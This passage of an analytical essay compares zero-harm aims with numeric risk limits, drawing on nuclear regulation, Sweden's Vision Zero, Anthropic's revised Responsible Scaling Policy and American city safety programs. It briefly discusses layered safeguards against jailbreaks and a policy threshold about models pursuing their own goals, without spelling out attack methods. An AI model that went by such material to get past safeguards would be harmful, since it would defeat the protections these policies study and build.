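The last column assumes 95 percent confidence and independent tests that resemble real attempts. Nobody could observe a risk of 1 in 150,000 a year directly, but a developer could hire 450 people to try to get past its safeguards on biology. The developer can't test the 1 in 1,000 figure in the second column this way, and if the true figure is ten times higher, the remaining risk is also ten times higher.

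A developer might try to meet a permitted risk of 1 in 150 with two layers, such as training the model to refuse, which fails one time in ten, and a separate filter on its answers, which fails one time in fifteen. The combined failure rate is 1 in 150 only if the two layers fail independently. If every trick that gets past the filter also gets past the training, the two layers together fail as often as the filter alone, which is ten times the permitted risk. This is why the FAA treats separate failures as a single failure until a manufacturer proves them independent.

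The same calculation gives a capability threshold. If the best available safeguards for biology fail one time in 150, the developer can go no further than a model that would carry a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 without safeguards. If a more capable model would raise that risk to 1 in 100, the developer would have to wait until it had safeguards that failed only one time in 1,500.

Equal shares are the simplest choice, but Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a budget that a developer can allocate where it expects the most benefit. A developer that wanted to sell coding tools might give half its share to attacks on infrastructure, and would then need biology safeguards that failed at most one time in 200. American rocket launch rules offer a precedent for this flexibility. As Koessler and colleagues recount, operators used to face a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three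 hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. The FAA replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, about the same total.

Deciding which risk to count is harder. For dangers that exist without AI, such as an engineered pandemic, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds, and would measure it in absolute terms. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. But if each of the five developers used the other four's models as its baseline, all of them might report adding almost no risk, and the total could exceed 1 in 10,000 even though no developer had exceeded its share.

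The risk limit used to set these safeguards is lax by nuclear standards, though the safeguards sound demanding. It is ten times higher than ONR's upper limit for an accident that kills 100 people, and it applies to a vastly greater harm. If the regulator adopted ONR's lower limit of 1 in 10 million, the safeguards on biology could fail only one time in 150,000.

### What a yearly limit adds up to

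A yearly limit on risk can sound stricter than it is because the risk accumulates. If the chance of catastrophe is p every year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over a century, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1 percent. A yearly chance of 1 percent adds up to about 63 percent, and a catastrophe becomes more likely than not after 69 years.

Campos and colleagues give the example of a tolerance of no more than a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over ten years, that would permit a 65 percent chance of at least one such event. A regulator would do better to decide how much total risk it can accept over a long period, then calculate the yearly limit from that. To keep the risk over a century to 0.1 percent, for example, it would have to set the limit at about 1 in 100,000 per year.

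### Does a number license deaths?

Nelson's objection that any goal above zero permits the remaining harm is serious here. It is hard to imagine a minister announcing that a 1 percent chance of extinction over a century is tolerable.

Koessler and colleagues point out that a developer already accepts some risk whenever it goes ahead with a model. A city that opens a street to traffic at 50 km/h has likewise accepted some chance of deaths there, whether or not it publishes a figure. Campos and colleagues say a company sets its tolerance through the safeguards it chooses, and most outsiders can't tell from those safeguards how much risk it has accepted. If a minister's announcement of such a figure would cause outrage, that is a reason to make it, because people can't object to a risk that nobody has told them about.

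Britain's limits on nuclear risk came out of this sort of openness. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the safety authorities publish their thinking on risk for public discussion. According to ONR, the paper that followed in 1988 compared nuclear risks with others that society bears in return for benefits. Both papers on AI likewise call for regulators to set the tolerance, since a company has no standing to decide what risk everyone else should bear.

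This reply refutes the claim that naming a number creates the risk. But naming one can still do harm, because a company that would rather stop reducing a risk can use the published limit as a justification. The current revision of the British principles partly supports this concern. ONR's consultation paper (2026) proposes that inspectors seek no further improvements once a risk is below the lower limit. It would also raise the corresponding level for yearly radiation doses outside a site from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. The revision is partly a response to a government taskforce that had asked for a fresh look at how much nuclear risk is tolerable, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

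ONR's reason is sensible, since inspectors' time is scarce and these risks are very small. It also says that the lower limit is not a target, and operators still have a legal ALARP duty. But the change shows that the two limits serve different purposes. The upper limit is the level of risk above which an operator must act or stop, and it is hard to see how that licenses anything. The objection applies mainly to the lower limit, below which inspectors leave the operator alone. A regulator who thought no chance of an AI catastrophe was small enough to ignore could set an upper limit without a lower one.

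## The case for a distant ideal with nearer, graded targets

An organization can also combine a distant ideal with interim targets. The ideal keeps people from settling for the latest target, and each target gives them a definite goal to plan for that they would be embarrassed to miss.

The targets have to lead towards the ideal, and Rizzi and Strandroth, in *Road Safety Analysis*, describe how planners try to ensure this under Vision Zero. Planners first set out how roads and vehicles will change under existing plans, then check which deaths and injuries from recent crashes would still happen on those future roads. These show how far the plans fall short of zero, and planners can test further measures against them. In the Australian state of Victoria, which aims to eliminate road trauma by 2050, researchers worked backwards from that goal. They drew the highways the state would need by then,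 so that planners could compare them with the existing ones.

Sweden has combined an aim of zero with interim targets for more than 25 years. Anthropic moved to a somewhat similar arrangement in February 2026, when it gave up a policy that had implied it would stop work if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

### Sweden's three interim targets

Soon after adopting Vision Zero, Sweden set itself the target of halving road deaths by 2007. It has set two more since.

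| Set in | Baseline | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 537 deaths in 1996 | At most 270 in 2007 | Missed, with 471 deaths |
| 2009 | About 440 a year in 2006–08 | At most 220 in 2020 | Met, with 204 deaths |
| 2020 | About 266 a year in 2017–19 | At most 133 in 2030 | Still open, with 229 deaths in 2023 |

Sweden missed the first target by about 200 deaths. Annual road deaths rose at first, to 591 in 2000, and in 2007 they were only 13 percent lower than in the year Parliament adopted Vision Zero. After ten years, a reviewer could reasonably have called the policy a failure.

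Sweden met the second target partly because the pandemic reduced traffic in 2020 and the official count has left out suicides since 2010, although the baseline included them. But it had already come within one death of the target in 2019, before the pandemic, so most of the improvement was real.

To meet the third target, Sweden would have to cut deaths by 42 percent between 2023 and 2030. Eveby and Håkansson report that Trafikverket, the national roads agency, considers this hard to achieve without extensive efforts right away. Progress on serious injuries is harder to judge, because hospitals have had to report them to the national database only since 2021.

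After 2007 the government kept Vision Zero and did not declare 471 deaths acceptable. But the new ceiling for 2020 was only 50 deaths lower than the one Sweden had just missed, and Sweden had another 13 years to meet it. This is a weakness of interim targets, because whoever sets them can also postpone them. The zero aim doesn't prevent postponement, but it does mean that officials can't present it as success, since even the original target would have left 270 people dead.

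### Tracking speed, barriers and helmets

A death count alone is a poor tool for managing road safety. At around 220 deaths a year, chance would typically move the figure by about 15 in either direction, so random variation can hide a modest improvement. A missed target also doesn't show which part of the work went wrong.

For the 2020 target, Sweden therefore added targets for conditions that affect how many people die, such as the share of traffic keeping to the speed limit. Rizzi and Strandroth call these conditions safety performance indicators. Trafikverket, Sweden's transport agency, publishes an analysis of the results every year. In the 2023 analysis, as Eveby and Håkansson summarize it, the agency called for better speed compliance, more median barriers, rebuilding many junctions and crossings, and helmets on 80 percent of cyclists. It also called for lowering the speed limit from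 50 km/h to 30 or 40 km/h on just over 11,000 km of urban roads. Officials can learn from the analysis both that the 2030 target is slipping and what to do about it.

The indicators are based on a model of what makes a crash survivable. Rizzi and Strandroth describe the version for people in cars, which combines a car with a five-star rating in European crash tests, a road with a four-star safety rating, and a driver who is sober, belted and within the speed limit. If one element is missing, another has to make up for it. When a researcher compared the model with actual deaths and serious injuries, it matched them with a few exceptions, such as collisions with heavy trucks.

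The indicators and the number of deaths don't always move together. Sweden met its 2020 target for deaths even though only about half of traffic on national roads kept to the speed limit, against a target of 80 percent. Safer cars and roads probably made up for some of the speeding. Sweden would have thought it was failing if it had tracked only speed, and it might have stopped worrying about speed if it had tracked only deaths.

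### How much credit the aim deserves

The evidence for particular measures is much better than the evidence for Vision Zero as a whole. The best example is the "2+1" road, which has three lanes, a barrier between the two directions, and an overtaking lane that periodically switches sides. Engineers can fit one into an ordinary 13-meter road without widening it. Rizzi and Strandroth cite a 2009 analysis that found 80 percent fewer deaths on newly built 2+1 roads. They want investigators to study the remaining deaths case by case, since a single death of a new kind could justify changes across the whole road system.

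Seat-belt reminders also worked well. In the mid-1990s, only 40 percent of the car occupants killed on Swedish roads wore a belt, although most people in traffic did. A group from government, research, insurance and the car industry found that more campaigns would achieve little, because most people who didn't wear belts already approved of them. So the group wrote a specification for a device that would remind them to buckle up. The reminder became part of Europe's crash-test ratings, and most new cars in Europe now have one. In a 2008 study, 97.5 percent of drivers wore belts in cars with a reminder and 85.8 percent in cars without, so the share not wearing belts was more than four-fifths lower with a reminder. Some of that gap may be because careful people bought the newer cars.

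Roundabouts and speed cameras both reduce the speed of crashes. Eveby and Håkansson note that a roundabout designed for safety is often smaller and tighter than one designed to keep cars moving. Sweden's cameras are meant more to slow drivers down than to fine them, so the authorities signpost every one. Fewer than 5 percent of vehicles exceed the limit at the cameras, and more than 70 percent of Swedes have favored them in every survey since 2006.

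Rizzi and Strandroth explain how to tell whether a safety measure has saved lives. When a road gets a barrier, researchers need to compare the change in deaths there with the change on a similar road without one over the same period, because traffic, weather and policing change as well. They also have to allow for luck, since a road that engineers chose after an unusually bad year would probably have improved anyway.

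Nobody can test Vision Zero itself this way, because we can't observe Sweden without it, but other countries offer a rough comparison. Great Britain set targets for reducing casualties but had no national zero aim, and its road deaths fell by 51 percent between 1997 and 2019, from 3,599 to 1,752. Sweden's fell by 59 percent over the same period. Cars became safer in both countries, and both went through the recession of 2008, when road deaths fell across much of Europe. The comparison suggests that Sweden would have had most of its improvement without the zero aim, though it is too crude to estimate the rest.

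The aim may still have influenced which measures Sweden chose. A 2+1 road makes more sense to an engineer who expects drivers to drift across the center line and wants them to survive it than to one who thinks they should simply stay in lane. But the work on seat-belt reminders grew out of a finding from the mid-1990s, before Parliament voted on Vision Zero in 1997. Some of the thinking behind Vision Zero was therefore already influencing road safety work, and the vote gave it money and authority.

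### Anthropic's implied promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had an ideal of a kind, keeping catastrophic risk acceptable, and a series of steps for reaching it. In the executive summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep "risks below acceptable levels". The steps were capability thresholds and matching safeguards, grouped into numbered levels. If a model was about to need a level of safeguards that Anthropic hadn't reached, the company was supposed to pause.

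Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has always allowed for exceptions, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was heading recklessly towards global catastrophe. In 2024 it broadened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and if it did, it would press the American government to regulate.

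Anthropic activated its third level of protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model was unable to help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons. That month it also narrowed the threats that the level's security measures had to withstand. According to Anthropic's record of its changes, the old wording exempted it from protecting models against sophisticated insiders only if they worked for a state, and the new wording removed that condition. The company called the revision minor, and it may have been sensible, but it lowered a requirement just as Anthropic had to meet it.

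Anthropic's models were also close to a higher threshold, which covered models able to do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to show in writing how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with one that did not include the threshold.

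### What replaced the promise

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, since catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic accepted that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

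The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks safety requires. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and was still current on Anthropic's website in early December. It lists Anthropic's commitments and its recommendations in adjoining columns of a table, and they can differ widely. For example, Anthropic promises to extend its existing third-level protections to cover the danger from a model that could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded group would need to design a new biological weapon. It recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry, under which developers should make a strong argument that their models won't make such an attack significantly more likely, and would probably need security good enough to stop a state from stealing the model.

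Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, but it promises to follow them in one case. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

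Two kinds of document are meant to make up for the lost promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of dated goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. In Risk Reports, published every three to six months, the company must estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards, say whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve any report whose case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway.

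### Karnofsky's case for achievable goals

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, helped invent this kind of policy in 2023. He now thinks it was a mistake to set the original goals by working out which safeguards would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could build them in time. Based on what happened inside Anthropic, he thinks the best goals are "ambitious but achievable".

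Karnofsky's example of success is the defense against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. To reach the policy's third level, Anthropic had to make its models hard to trick into helping with biological or chemical weapons. Researchers prioritized new filters largely because of this requirement. Getting many busy teams to cooperate was harder. Some had to fit the filters into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, while others dealt with customers whose harmless questions the filters had blocked. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, only some teams would have made this a priority, and the defenses would have stayed weak. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

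Security at the same level went less well. Some staff thought the goal was to stop even a skilled employee with authorized access from stealing a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company would probably have met without some of its most prominent measures. The policy did get Anthropic to invest more in security, but he worries that the emphasis on model theft drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company safer overall.

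The later levels worked worst. People at Anthropic generally understood them to require protection against theft by states, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it except by pausing, possibly for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. The urgency of the earlier work disappeared, and staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope the requirement never applied.

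The distant goals also put pressure on the company's judgment. Everyone knew that if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, it might have to stop development on its own. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that its assessments had become uncomfortably subjective. This fits his account, since such pressure can distort subjective tests the most.

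This is useful evidence, but it comes from one company and from the person who had spent a year arguing for the change. The jailbreak goal was achievable, and it also came with the threat of a pause, which may help explain its success. Karnofsky attributes most of the goal's force to everyone knowing that it was public and had the leadership's support. He may be right, but the one clear success happened under the threat of a pause, so it can't show that achievable goals work as well without one.

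### The critics and the replies

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to accept it, with reservations. They point out that Anthropic had three options. It could pause when its safeguards fell short, and fall behind. It could keep the promise to pause but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could openly drop the promise. They prefer the last option because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

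Critics still think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks now that it has dropped the promise. Breaking the old promise would have caused a scandal, and keeping it would have been a credible warning to governments. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. Critics also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has cut too much from the public version for readers to assess it. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to ask for a review in other cases.

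Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that anyone who doubted this couldn't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

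Hubinger replies that he had claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, gives a better answer. He concedes that the company and many of its staff, himself included, made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they should have, and calls this poor judgment. But he considers the new policy a substantial improvement and wishes critics would spend more time on its contents. Mowshowitz finds that hard to do if Anthropic can drop the new statements as easily as the old ones.

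Their deeper disagreement is about what makes a company keep its word. Karnofsky complains that people treated the old commitments as sacred, which made a flawed policy very hard to fix. Mowshowitz answers that outsiders' anger was the only way to enforce it. He thinks public aspirations make a company more likely to act, but do little to hold it once it has decided not to. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and bad performance reviews to be strong enough incentives. Those would work on an engineer who is behind schedule, but would do much less to restrain the leaders, who conduct the reviews and can change the goals.

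Chris Painter of METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no clear moment of alarm. Karnofsky doubts that thresholds provide such a moment. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its third level of protections, and despite a well-funded randomized trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, though it could no longer show that the risk was low. He expects the company to remain in this uncertain position for a long time, during which a unilateral pause would look like a false alarm. If he is right, the case for an automatic pause is weaker, but Risk Reports are also less likely to alarm anyone, since they will have to describe the same ambiguous evidence.

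### The first goals and the first delay

Anthropic has met several of its Roadmap goals. By early April 2026 it had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how keeping data for longer could improve its safeguards. Neither goal was very demanding, since a company can launch a project whenever it chooses.

Anthropic set itself a more demanding goal in February 2026. It pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and it wanted to build an in-house method that could find at least as many serious weaknesses in its filters for biological and chemical weapons as all those outsiders together. It had only moderate confidence of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026 with an automated system, after comparing it with bounty programs that had run from April to September.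 This is the kind of goal Karnofsky had in mind, because failure was possible and the comparison has a definite answer, although Anthropic made the comparison itself.

In the same month, Anthropic added a goal about the speed of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company will write a policy framework on the subject because rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough on their own.

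At the end of November, Anthropic slowed down voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that nobody can reduce risk to zero but that the right choices can make it very small. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. No particular incident prompted this. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN's Eadicicco (2026) adds that the company paused the general release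 of new advanced models.

Mowshowitz offered in his essay to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. The delay doesn't yet oblige him to do so. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but it is short compared with the years that Karnofsky thought protection against states might take. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. The delay does show that a company can slow down without a rule that forces it to, and Anthropic had explicitly reserved the right to do so. But it could also have kept to its schedule without breaking its policy.

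In the same essay, Amodei proposed legislation, including limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. This partly answers an objection from Williams and Freund, who had said that a company blaming a collective action problem should push harder for rules to solve it.

### Where the two cases part

On paper, Sweden and Anthropic now each have a distant standard, dated steps towards it and regular public reports. Anthropic's standard is lower, since the company wants catastrophic risk to be "reliably low" and doesn't say how low, but other differences matter more.

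Sweden had much less to lose than Anthropic by keeping its ideal. When it missed the 2007 target by 200 deaths, no road had to close, and the government could admit the failure and set another target. Under Anthropic's old policy, failure might have meant stopping the company's main business while competitors carried on. Sweden's record therefore shows that an ideal can survive years of disappointing results when those responsible lose little by failing, but it gives little reason to think that a company would keep an ideal that might ruin it.

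Progress toward zero is also harder to measure for AI risk than for road deaths. Swedish analysts know roughly how many deaths a median barrier prevents, so they can estimate how many more another hundred kilometers of barriers would prevent. Anthropic can show that its automated system finds more holes in its filters than outsiders do, which presumably makes an attack less likely, but it has no accepted way to work out by how much. It could meet every goal on its Roadmap for years without knowing whether the overall risk had fallen.

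Vision Zero and Anthropic's policy differ most sharply in what happens when other people behave badly. Vision Zero requires road designers to do more if drivers ignore the rules, while Anthropic's policy allows the company to do less than it believes safety requires if competitors ignore the recommendations.

Anthropic can fairly reply that its position differs from that of Trafikverket, Sweden's road authority. It can't rebuild a competitor's model the way Trafikverket can rebuild a dangerous junction, and drivers don't move to another country's roads when Sweden lowers a speed limit. A government with power over every developer would be a closer equivalent. Anthropic's limited control explains why it can't promise that the whole industry will be safe, but it is a weaker reason for not holding its own models to the standard, just as a Swedish town that can't fix the national highways is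 still responsible for its own crossings.

Anthropic could move closer to the Swedish approach without promising to pause. It already has to state in its Risk Reports whether it meets the standard it recommends to others. Where it doesn't, it could call that its own failure, whatever its competitors were doing, and set a date for meeting the standard.

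## Whether a zero aim motivates people and draws resources

Calling every shortfall a failure helps only if someone then works harder to correct it or finds the money to do so. Supporters of a zero aim think it inspires people who would be content with an ordinary target, and that leaders who have publicly declared the aim will find it awkward to refuse funds. Critics expect staff to dismiss a goal nobody can reach, and politicians to declare the aim without funding it.

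### Twenty-seven companies that chose zero

The most detailed evidence on motivation comes from companies that had adopted a zero accident vision. For *Success factors for the implementation of a Zero Accident Vision (ZAV)* (2015), Zwetsloot, Kines and colleagues surveyed 8,819 managers and workers at 27 such companies in seven European countries. They also interviewed representatives of 22 companies and held workshops with 23. About half the companies were manufacturers, and seven were construction companies.

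Respondents answered the questionnaire's 71 items on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (good). Some items covered the company's and the respondent's commitment to zero accidents. Others covered communication, whether managers put safety first when production was behind, how fairly the company treated people who reported incidents, and what it learned from accidents.

Company and individual commitment scored highest, each averaging 3.39. Managers gave higher scores than workers on ten of the eleven topics, and the gap was widest on fair treatment of people who report incidents. Being prepared for unexpected events and recovering from them scored lowest, at 2.86. This is worrying for anyone who hopes a zero aim will help prevent catastrophes, although the score is based on only two items.

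Workers at the 27 companies also rated their managers' conduct on safety higher than workers at more than 200 companies and sites in an international database rated theirs. Ratings of workmates showed no consistent difference. The vision therefore seems to be linked more to how managers handle safety than to how workmates do, though nobody knows how many companies in the database also had a zero vision.

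Zwetsloot, Kines and colleagues (2017) wrote in *The importance of commitment, communication, culture and learning*, a later article on the same data, that this commitment is very likely the main driver of long-term safety improvements. The study can't show that, because the researchers recruited companies for already being committed to zero. High commitment scores were therefore close to guaranteed, and a company that had tried the vision and dropped it would not have qualified. The researchers also had no comparison group, surveyed each company only once, and couldn't compare accident rates because countries and industries define accidents differently.

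The cause could easily run the other way. A company with good managers and few accidents can declare a zero vision without embarrassment, whereas one that had three deaths last year may hesitate. The 2015 report admits most of these limits and describes its conclusions as first evidence, not final. (Sherratt and Dainty did later compare accident rates at British construction firms, and their results did not favor the firms with zero policies.)

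The survey is still evidence against the claim that a zero aim always makes people cynical. Workers, who had less reason than managers to flatter the company, averaged 3.35 on personal commitment. Some companies could have steered the questionnaire towards their more enthusiastic staff, but even then, thousands of people seem able to work under a zero vision and take it seriously.

### Builders, steelworkers and councillors

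Sherratt (2014), in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, found more mixed reactions. She studied five large contractors that advertised slogans such as "Mission Zero" on their websites and site hoardings, and compared this publicity with what managers and workers said on site. Some people treated zero as a philosophy and others as a target, and the version on site differed from the one at head office. She warned that the programs may make some people more committed while others detach themselves from a goal they think a dangerous industry can't reach. She still concluded that zero had a necessary place in the industry.

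A zero aim can also motivate managers to do the wrong thing. A manager who believes every accident is preventable can come to believe that someone must be at fault for each one. Kortleven and Twaalfhoven (2016), in *The corporate quest for zero accidents*, studied Tata Steel in IJmuiden, the Netherlands. In principle, a zero accident vision directs attention to the root causes of unsafe situations and away from individual blame. But Tata's safety policy focused heavily on employees' behavior, and several managers insisted on punishing people who broke the rules. Kortleven and Twaalfhoven think the ambition to eliminate all accidents partly encouraged this, and that punishment could in turn make the ambition harder to achieve.

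The Swedish councillors who called Vision Zero important but unrealistic also disagreed about what it required. Roos and Nyberg (2005) interviewed these 20 politicians in 13 municipalities for *Kommunpolitikers syn på trafiksäkerhet*. About half thought the best way to slow traffic was to build physical obstacles. The rest emphasized changing drivers' behavior and attitudes, even though eight years earlier Parliament had made designers responsible for coping with drivers' mistakes.

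Several of the councillors were frustrated because they had little money for road safety, which often lost out to other priorities, and the shortage could delay decisions. An engineer or councillor who already wants safer roads may gain little from more inspiration.

### Experiments with very hard goals

Elvebakk's doubt about Vision Zero was that someone who aims for no deaths and someone who aims for as few as possible would both just do their best. Psychologists have tested something close to this. Locke and Latham (2002), in *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation*, reviewed decades of research on goals. People with a specific, hard goal generally did better than people told to do their best, because "your best" lets each person decide what is good enough. Harder goals improved performance until people reached the limit of their ability or lost commitment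 to the goal.

That is some support for a demanding aim, but the hard goals in such experiments are usually ones that a few people can reach. Commitment also matters more as goals get harder. In *Effect of Goal Acceptance on the Relationship of Goal Difficulty to Performance*, Erez and Zidon (1984) gave technicians and engineers a series of increasingly difficult goals. Performance improved with difficulty while people accepted the goals, but declined with difficulty once they rejected them. This could explain why one builder on Sherratt's sites became more committed and another lost interest under the same slogan.

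The closest experimental match to an almost unreachable aim is a business simulation. In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017), people ran a simulated company with either a moderate goal or an extremely ambitious one. The ambitious goal helped a few do very well, but many others abandoned it for an easier one, or concentrated on survival when bankruptcy threatened. Average performance was no better than with the moderate goal, and people became more willing to take risks.

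An AI company is more like these simulated firms than like the Swedish road agency. If it can't meet a safety goal and fears losing its business to a competitor, its leaders may well make survival their goal instead. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic fits this pattern. He says staff made progress on jailbreaks but lost their urgency about protection against states.

None of these experiments tested an aim like Sweden's, which has no deadline and comes with interim targets. Participants had a score to reach in a session and knew by the end whether they had reached it. A Swedish engineer could reject "nobody dies" as a goal for this year and still accept "at most 220 deaths in 2020". The experiments are therefore strongest as evidence against a zero target, and they suggest that people working under a zero aim need interim targets they can accept. They are weaker evidence about how a zero aim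 affects the people who decide how much money safety gets.

### American cities that declared zero

More than 45 American communities had committed to Vision Zero by August 2022, many with a deadline of ten years or less. Auditors have since examined several of these programs, and their reports are the best evidence of whether such commitments lead to funding.

In Washington, D.C., funding came late. The city launched its program in 2015 and aimed for no traffic deaths or serious injuries by 2024. According to WTOP's *Audit suggests DC’s program of eliminating traffic deaths is not working* (2023), the city auditor, Kathy Patterson, found that the division responsible had no funding until 2020 and then received less than $1 million. The city council passed a more ambitious law in 2020. WABA (2023), a cyclists' advocacy group, reported that officials had expected the law to cost $171 million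 over four years and that most of its costlier parts remained unfunded. Traffic deaths rose in nearly every year of the program and reached 52 in 2023, which Patterson called a 16-year high in WTOP's *DC needs more cameras, traffic stops to make streets safer, official says* (2024).

Portland, Oregon, adopted Vision Zero in 2016. Traffic deaths fell at first, then rose to 64 in 2021 and 69 in 2023. OPB (2024), the state's public broadcaster, reported that the transportation bureau had a $32 million shortfall after five years of cuts. The city auditor also blamed the pandemic, hiring freezes and the state's control over some speed limits. In Austin, a May 2026 audit also listed limited funding among the obstacles, along with incomplete crash data and streets outside the city's jurisdiction (CultureMap Austin, *Austin pedestrian safety audit hindered by gaps in crash data*).

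Los Angeles is a more interesting case because the aim did attract money. In 2015 its mayor set a goal of no traffic deaths by 2025. The consultants who evaluated the program, in KPMG's *Vision Zero Program Independent Evaluation* (2023), show its budget growing from $0.6 million in the first year to $50 million in 2019–20. But the city was slow to spend it. KPMG examined four of the program's accounts:

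| Account | Years | Budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street corridor projects | 2018–23 | $65.3 million | $17.6 million |
| Traffic signals | 2018–23 | $42.4 million | $13.2 million |
| Education and outreach | 2017–23 | $5.5 million | $2.4 million |
| Bus stop lighting | 2018–23 | $2.8 million | $1.1 million |

Together these accounts had $116 million, and the city had spent $34 million of it. It had committed some of the rest to contracts but had spent nothing from the 2022 and 2023 traffic signal budgets.

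Much of the trouble was staffing. The city froze hiring from March 2020 to June 2021, and up to half the jobs in some Vision Zero units were vacant. KPMG thought the city could have protected such a high-priority program from the freeze. The steering committee had stopped meeting in 2018, and nobody monitored spending against the budget. The Los Angeles Times' *An audit of L.A.'s program to fix deadly streets outlines its many failures* (2025) adds that the city had left nearly half of 56 planned actions unfinished at the end of 2023, although all were due by 2020.

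The city also cut back on traffic enforcement. Traffic citations and drunk-driving arrests in 2020 were roughly half what they had been when the program began. A Vision Zero budget can therefore overstate a city's effort, because the police can withdraw officers from traffic duty while the transportation department installs new signals.

Los Angeles had 336 traffic deaths in 2023. It was supposed to reach zero in 2025 but had 290 that year, 60 more than the number of homicides, according to LAist's *Once again, more people were killed in collisions on LA streets*. By then the city had allocated more than $334 million over about a decade, or roughly $10 a year per resident.

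The work itself appears to have done some good. A presentation by the Office of the City Administrative Officer (2025) reports that crashes that killed or seriously injured pedestrians fell by 61 percent on West Adams Boulevard after the city removed traffic lanes and added flashing beacons at crossings. Some of that drop may be luck, since the city chose dangerous streets to work on. But the program had redesigned only 20 miles of street, in a city where 6 percent of the streets account for 65 percent of the severe and fatal crashes. KPMG also credits the program with more than 800 signals that give pedestrians a head start over turning cars, and says it made these projects possible.

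Funding can't fully explain the results in these cities, because traffic deaths rose across the United States during the pandemic. Results also varied between cities with the same aim. From 2015 to 2021, the death rate fell from 4.52 to 3.58 per 100,000 people in San Francisco but barely changed in New York. It seems that declaring a zero aim can help to start a program and get it a budget, but doesn't ensure that the program has staff or that its committee keeps meeting.

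KPMG recommended that Los Angeles adopt a longer timetable because the city never had a realistic chance of reaching zero in ten years. A growing number of American cities have moved their target date to 2050. A later date makes the goal more believable, but it falls so long after current mayors' terms end that none of them will have to answer for missing it. Mayors would find it harder to avoid responsibility for annual figures on money spent and streets rebuilt.

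### Elvik's warning about spending too much

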